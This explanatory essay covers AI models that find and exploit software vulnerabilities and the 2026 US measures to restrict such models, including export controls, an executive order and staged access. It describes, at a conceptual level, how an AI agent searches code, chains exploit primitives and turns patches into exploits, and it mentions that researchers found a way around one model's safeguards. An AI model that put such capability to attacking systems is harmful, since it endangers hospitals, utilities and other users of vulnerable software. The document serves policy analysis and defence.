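# Cyber capability as a ground for restricting AI models, and what automated exploit discovery does to the defence balance

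## Software flaws, exploits, patches and the terms of the debate

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not, such as reveal a password file or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. For decades, only a small number of trained people could find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. AI models can now do both. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports that the model found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. Two months later the US government restricted access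 to two of the company's newer models.

Whether to restrict such models depends a good deal on how software breaks and how people repair it, so it helps to follow one flaw from start to finish.

### The life of one flaw

Two volunteers maintain a small, hypothetical free library (code that other programs reuse) for reading picture files. A photo app, a hospital's records system and a cheap security camera all use it. In 2015 one of the volunteers writes the part that handles captions, which sets aside a fixed amount of memory and copies the caption into it. The volunteer forgets to add a length check, so a very long caption spills into memory that the program needs for other things.

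Ordinary captions are too short to trigger the flaw, so it causes no trouble for eleven years. Throughout that time it is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Eleven years is not unusual. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. But age alone means little. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an old flaw may be harmless, and that somebody may have found an unpatched flaw years ago and kept quiet about it.

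In 2026 a security researcher notices the missing check. She makes a picture with a very long caption, and the program crashes when she opens it. Her picture is a proof of concept, an input that shows a vulnerability can be triggered but falls short of a full exploit. She could publish what she knows, but that would alert criminals at the same time as the hospital. She could try to sell it, but buyers pay for working exploits, and she has only produced a crash. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and they read those prices as payment for exclusive, working capability.

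She writes to the volunteers privately, as most of the profession recommends. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, means reporting a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from a long-standing coordination centre for such reports, assigns roles to those involved. The researcher is both finder and reporter. The volunteers are the "vendor", even though they sell nothing. The hospital is a deployer, which has to install the fix. If the volunteers don't answer, or if dozens of companies turn out to use the library, a coordinator such as a national cybersecurity agency can step in.

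A disclosure deadline keeps a maintainer from putting off a reported flaw indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they do, gives users another 30 days to install it (Willis, 2025). *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that attackers may find the same flaw on their own during a long embargo, while it is being kept secret, and that an embargo with many participants tends to leak.

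The volunteers then reproduce the crash, decide whether an outsider could cause it, check which versions have the flaw, write a fix, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Pesoli and colleagues stress that open-source volunteers often do this work on nights and weekends, and that a false report can take as much work as a true one. Suppose the work takes five weeks in this example.

They release the fix, but the hospital is still exposed, because the company that sells its records system first has to build the new version of the library into its own product. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and argues that it considerably lengthens the life of many flaws. The hospital then has to install the update, and it has good reasons to wait. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists several: staff may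 need to test the patch, wait for a scheduled outage, or update other software that depends on it. Makers of safety-critical equipment may require lengthy testing and certification, and a customer who installs a patch without the maker's approval can lose the warranty. In the invented case, the photo app updates itself within days and the hospital takes two months. The camera's manufacturer no longer supports that model, so the camera stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

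Remediation is all the work after discovery: checking a report, ranking it, writing the fix, shipping it and installing it. In this story, most of the time went to remediation, while discovery took an afternoon.

### Why a published fix helps attackers

The volunteers' fix is a single new line that checks the length of the caption. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was and roughly what it allowed. Security people call this patch diffing. It also works on commercial software, but takes much more skill because the attacker has only the compiled program and not the source code.

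From that moment the flaw is an N-day, a vulnerability already disclosed or patched but still open on systems that have not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it. For open-source software, the gap can begin before users have anything to install, because developers often put the fix in a public code repository before releasing the new version. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic's Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release for 18 security fixes in the Firefox browser. They regard Firefox as close to the best case, since it downloads its own updates and needs only a restart.

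Vendors have tried shipping fixes without announcing the vulnerabilities, but CISA's guide advises against it because far fewer people install an update when the release notes don't mention a vulnerability. Vendors therefore have to disclose the flaw publicly, which also informs attackers.

This was tolerable because attackers were slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and a public exploit for the 2023 flaw known as Citrix Bleed took about two weeks. Xiao and colleagues give both cases and report that Mythos Preview turned some recent patches into exploits within hours.

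### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The researcher's long caption crashed the program because it filled the neighbouring memory with junk. To take control, an attacker must choose exactly what is written there, even though the operating system shuffles the layout of memory to prevent this. One flaw is often not enough, because it may let the attacker write to memory without knowing where anything is. He then needs a second flaw that reveals the layout. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, distinguish between turning vulnerabilities into "primitives", which are small forbidden abilities such as reading or writing a piece of memory, and combining those primitives into a complete attack. They were worried that Mythos Preview could do both.

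A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and bad at writing exploits for them. Carlini and colleagues gave an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, several hundred attempts at exploiting flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice. On the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The target was a test version without the browser's outer layers of protection, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear, because older models were already good at that. Anyone who wants to restrict a model for its "cyber capability" should therefore specify whether they mean finding vulnerabilities or writing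 exploits. Withholding a model that writes exploits does little to stop discovery if models already on sale find most of the same flaws.

To turn a working exploit into an attack, somebody still has to pick targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Many intruders log in with a stolen password instead of using an exploit.

Loose use of the word "bug" also hides the difference between a defect and a vulnerability. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports from Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues say that all were true positives. Pesoli and colleagues, using Anthropic's published figures, count 22 vulnerabilities among the reports, 14 of them of high severity. These statements can both be true, since a program can have a real defect that is of no use to an attacker. But readers would get a rather different impression from a headline about 112 bugs than from one about 14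 serious vulnerabilities.

### How an AI agent searches, and why the skill is dual-use

An AI agent here means a language model that can use tools and take many steps without human intervention. Carlini and colleagues give their agent an isolated computer containing the target program and its source code, and a short request to look for a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test the guess. If the result is unclear, it adds diagnostic code and tries again. It finishes with either a report and a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing. To save effort, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting, and they start with the files rated 5. A final agent reviews the reports and discards the trivial ones.

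An agent's success at finding flaws depends heavily on whether it can check its own guesses. For memory errors like the caption flaw, a standard tool detects the bad access as it happens, so the agent can quickly rule out a wrong guess without taking up anyone's time. Logic errors are harder to check. If a login page lets in someone it shouldn't, nothing crashes, and the agent has to work out what the programmer intended.

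All of this applies to defenders too. An agent that can explain why a caption overflows needs little more to write the missing check. Carlini and colleagues say that the same general improvements in coding and reasoning made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting. Anthropic had not trained it specially for either. Abilities like these are called dual use because they serve both repair and attack. Even writing exploits has a defensive use. In one case, the researchers might have assumed from the source code that a standard protection would block an attack, and only the model's working exploit showed that the protection did not apply there.

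The offence-defence balance is how much money and effort it takes to attack successfully compared with preventing or containing the attack. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, though they concede that attackers may have it for a while first. They compare models that find exploits to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it fails. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a routine part of defence. The comparison is reasonable, though it comes from a company with such a model to sell.

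### Static defence and rapid remediation

Static defence is protection that an organisation sets up once and reviews on a fixed schedule. Examples are a hospital's firewall, quarterly audit and monthly patches. The term also includes barriers inside software that slow attackers without stopping them.

The case against slow patching predates AI. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2022 that the network perimeter "largely does not exist anymore", because most systems now connect directly to the internet, and that organisations should stop relying on monthly or quarterly scans to learn what software they run. AI also undermines the assumption that attacks require scarce human time and effort. A monthly patch cycle is safe enough if an expert needs several weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Tedious obstacles are useful if attackers get bored or run out of money, but boredom does not stop a model.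 Carlini and colleagues therefore expect protections that work by making attacks tedious to weaken, and hard barriers to keep their value. The distinction is not entirely clean, because they count randomising memory layout as a hard barrier but also describe Mythos Preview getting past it by combining a second vulnerability with the first.

The alternative is rapid remediation, shortening each delay between the report of a flaw and the installation of its fix. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates about once a week instead of about once a month. An organisation can turn on automatic updates and keep an up-to-date inventory of its software, so that when the picture library needs a patch, someone at the hospital knows which machines contain the library.

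Patching quickly is risky, because an untested patch can take down the records system on a busy morning. Souppaya and Scarfone think managers weigh this risk badly, because they see an outage from a patch as harm the organisation did to itself and a break-in as harm somebody else did to it. That seems right, but it doesn't help with the camera, which will never get a patch. The owner of equipment like that can only switch it off or isolate it from the rest of the network, so some static defence will remain whatever happens to patching.

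### What a government can restrict

People who argue about "restricting" a model often have different things in mind.

A government could control release by requiring developers to get a licence before offering a model to anyone. The United States has not done so. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, the president told agencies in June 2026 to build a classified test of hacking ability and to set a cyber threshold, the measured ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and receives special treatment. This part of the order authorises no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Developers can also hold a model back voluntarily. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through staged access, in which vetted defenders get the model first and everyone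 else gets it later, if at all.

Export law controls foreign access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that, although the rule covered only foreign persons, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The department ended the measure on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

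A narrower approach is to admit only vetted users. Whoever vets them has a lot of power, and A&O Shearman observe that the executive order contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

A developer can also keep a model open to all but block particular functions. It does this with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. Dual use makes this harder, because a hospital's own security tester and a criminal may type the same request. To address this, Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption.

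The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A company can close an account or tighten a filter on a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that an earlier US regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, set export controls on certain weights until the government rescinded it in 2025. The firm considers covered frontier models strong candidates for new controls.

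The debate is about how defence should change when finding and exploiting flaws becomes easy, and when, if ever, a developer or a government should hold a model back, and from whom. These questions are hard to answer separately because the usual reason for holding a model back is to give people like the two volunteers and the hospital time to fix flaws, and the delay helps only if they use it.

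## What governments have restricted so far, and on what authority

The restrictions of 2026 began with a company's own decision. The US government followed with an executive order, an export control and an informal request. Only the export control legally bound a developer, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was lawful.

### Anthropic's decision in April

No law required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April. In the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and test results, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". It gave vetted defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. It wanted eventually to release models of this class widely, but only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less risky model first. The programmer Simon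 Willison quotes this plan in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* and calls the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June, but not Mythos Preview, which came out in April. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Officials acted three days after the June release. The law firm HSF Kramer confuses the two Mythos models by calling the April one "Mythos 5", which wrongly implies that officials waited two months to act against it.

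### The executive order of 2 June

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump first delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

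Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides what score makes a model a covered frontier model. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by the same date. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

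In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no waiting period between that release and general release, so the length of that wait depends on what the developer and the officials agree. Some accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before general release. Fortune (2026), for example, writes of access "before broader release".

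Section 3(c) is a disclaimer that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The order also includes measures to widen access. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

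The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. It warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the time allowed is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about the models in federal systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

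### The export controls of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

Officials acted after they learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the administration disagreed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The administration blamed the company. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".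 Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter of protest.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Ordinarily a company finds out whether it needs an export licence by looking up its product in the Commerce Department's public rules. An "is informed" letter instead allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement can take effect at once, without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national, including those living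 in the United States.

A company that ships chipmaking equipment knows who is buying it, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The requirement took effect immediately, so Americans lost access too. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company might be able to comply with a similar letter without cutting off its American customers.

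The department partly reopened access two weeks later, on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because the government had approved each organisation on the list, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

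On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models. Lutnick's public explanation was vague. As Bove (2026) reports in Fortune, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

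Anthropic also publicly committed to give designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside government testers, and supply computing power for government research. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June, which agencies had not yet written. Anthropic presents the commitments as an extension of nearly two years of earlier cooperation, which may be fair, but it negotiated while its main new product was switched off.

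### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about that risk, but they know of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

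A more basic question is whether anyone exported anything. Under the regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their requests, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call this exchange a release of technology.

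The department's own record supports that view. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they think the bureau does not yet have it.

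According to the Harvard essay, the department will probably reply that access can lead to a transfer through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A foreign laboratory that sends enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its compiled form, yet the regulations do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should. The comparison seems good, but a court might not accept it in a matter of national security.

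The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention their answers.

The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Some of them may work directly with the weights, and giving a person the weights probably is a release of technology. That is a tiny share of the people who lost access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reports. (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

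Politicians and lawyers also questioned how the department had reached its decision. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House of Representatives raised concerns about the consequences for American competitiveness and future models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

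Some people suspected the government of acting on a grudge, because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security mentions this speculation and urges the department to end it by publishing its reasons. The suspicion is understandable, but within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

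Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

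A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, so Legion no longer needed most of what it had asked the court for. The court is now less likely to rule on the main question, and the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty. The department could make the basis for future controls clearer. Mayer Brown suggest that once the department has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control that applies to every developer.

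### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial reopening, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Only about 20 government-approved companies could use them at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown officials the models in advance and was starting with a limited preview at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch.

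Fortune reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the intelligence firm Stratfor reports that the company said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared the models for a broad launch.

No licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. As far as the public record shows, the officials relied on no specific legal power, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused their request. The request still reached further than Lutnick's letter in one way, because the letter formally restricted only foreigners, while the GPT-5.6 preview was deliberately closed to most American companies too, which an export control could hardly have achieved.

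### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

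There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on a published hacking test, and a list of what the government considers dangerous might help its adversaries. It is harder to see who would be at risk if the White House published the procedure for submitting a model.

Reporters have supplied what is known about the framework's contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported on 5 August that it would leave out cheaper open models. The exemption would spare small developers some work, but nobody could recall an exempt model that turned out to be good at writing exploits. Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants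 access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A small company can't easily prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

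The framework's text was still not public by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know by then, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments. As of early December, the text still does not appear to be public.

### Whether review has become mandatory

Critics with quite different politics say that the review is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, was published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The free-market R Street Institute describes the controls on Fable 5 as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the technology-minded right, makes much the same argument. All three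 rely heavily on the Anthropic letter, and two also cite the GPT-5.6 preview.

The published documents don't support calling the review "mandatory", if that means a legal duty. Section 3(c) bars agencies from using section 3 to create a licensing system, and no other published rule requires an American developer to submit a model for review. The framework's unpublished text might penalize developers who refuse, but the order gives agencies no authority to do that.

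Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law, so his letter did not violate the order, although it is hard to reconcile with a policy of voluntary cooperation.

HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the framework. Even if a court eventually threw out a letter imposing such controls, the developer could lose weeks of sales first. Conner goes further, saying the administration is punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. The Anthropic case only partly fits that claim. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 and, by its own account, had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with officials. The administration objected to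 how the company responded to the Amazon report after the launch. Cooperating before release may still be wise, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay online.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a law, which Anthropic says it wants. In its June statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

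On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and noted that it would not require model evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Had the bill been law in June, Lutnick would probably have struggled to use it to block Fable 5, because he would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk from a finding whose seriousness was in dispute.

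The Center for American Progress names two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing.

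### Rules in Europe, Britain and the American states

Other governments mostly require developers to assess and report cyber risks, and do not require approval before release. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The accompanying code of practice includes offensive hacking among those risks. The European Commission can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine those that refuse. Britain has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries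 out without meaningful human oversight, but not one in which a model helps a criminal write the exploit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

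## The case for holding back models above a cyber threshold

Most of the rules in Europe, Britain and the American states leave the decision to release a model with its developer. Some people think developers should keep the best hacking models from the general public for a time, and some of those people want governments to be able to insist on it. They include Anthropic's leadership and researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Hardly any of them want to lock such models away for good. They want a delay, and they argue for it roughly like this:

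1. AI models have quickly become much better at attacking software.
2. The models give this ability to people with no training in security.
3. Nobody can repair all the vulnerable software in use at once.
4. A developer cannot take back a release.
5. A delay therefore reduces harm, provided that people spend it making repairs.

### From a jump in ability to a delay

Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. A month before announcing it, Anthropic had described its predecessor, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Because the new skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning, any company that builds a better programming assistant may also get a model that can write exploits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, compared with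 every eight months previously.

There is less evidence about untrained users. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way of running commands on other people's machines, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But these users were still engineers at the company that built the model. IAPS argue more broadly that a shortage of skilled human operators has always limited how many attacks anyone can run. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a British government simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system, as did the other models.

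The claim about repair is the best supported of the four. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. This was partly because the search had been running for only several weeks, and partly because Anthropic was paying professionals to check the most serious reports by hand so as not to flood the maintainers. Organisations further downstream are even slower to install patches. IAPS cite a survey of 150 respondents by the security firm TXOne Networks, in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many feared downtime.

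In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) fear that software flaws, though each is fixable, will arrive faster than developers can test and ship the fixes. They compare this to Covid-19, which overwhelmed hospitals because cases arrived faster than staff could treat them. Holding a model back works like a quarantine, creating what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability.

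A developer can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall open weights. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, add that attackers can strip out an open model's safeguards, so a reviewer would have to judge it as if it had none. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a hosted model, within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, but it could not have recalled any exploits that users had already written or any answers that rivals had already collected for distillation. For hosted models, then, the argument justifies caution about the first weeks of access more than a long wait.

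### Why they expect defence to win and still fear the transition

Carlini and colleagues think defenders will have the advantage because they can run these models on new code before it ships. A flaw that a developer removes at that stage never reaches the hospital, so the hospital doesn't have to schedule an outage to patch it. An attacker with the same model would then search code that developers had already checked and fixed with a similar one.

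None of this helps with software already in use. A model that can check new code can also search twenty years of old code, and whoever finds a flaw first decides whether to get it fixed or exploit it. Carlini and colleagues expect a rough transition even if AI companies are careful about releases.

Attackers can also adopt new tools faster than defenders. A criminal doesn't need a procurement process or a test environment, and he hardly cares if his tool breaks something. A hospital has to supervise a new tool and fit it around equipment that runs all day. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". Many of them have neglected security for years without serious consequences because there were too few human attackers to target them all. If attacks come to require little human effort, being obscure will no longer protect these organizations.

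The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share this outlook. In a joint warning on 22 June, their heads wrote that AI will improve defence over time but lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

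People who favour restriction can fairly cite the agencies' statement for their premises, but not for their conclusion. In it, the agencies asked business leaders to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported equipment and rehearse for break-ins. They did not ask anyone to withhold a model, although Fable 5 was offline on the US government's orders that day. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expect advanced hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year despite the companies' restrictions. If so, a restriction can delay their spread by months at most. CyberScoop also notes that the statement does not specifically cite classified sources, so outsiders have to take the forecast largely on trust.

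### Staged access by the developer

The mildest form of restriction is "differential access", which needs no law. IAPS proposed it in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, as a way to shape who can use a hacking-capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three levels. Under "Promote Access", a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can. Under "Manage Access", it controls distribution and gives some defenders priority. Under "Deny by Default", only selected defenders get the model, so even the strictest level is not a ban.

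Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the idea, suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three later joined Project Glasswing. OpenAI has taken a looser approach, with wider distribution and safeguards that vary by user.

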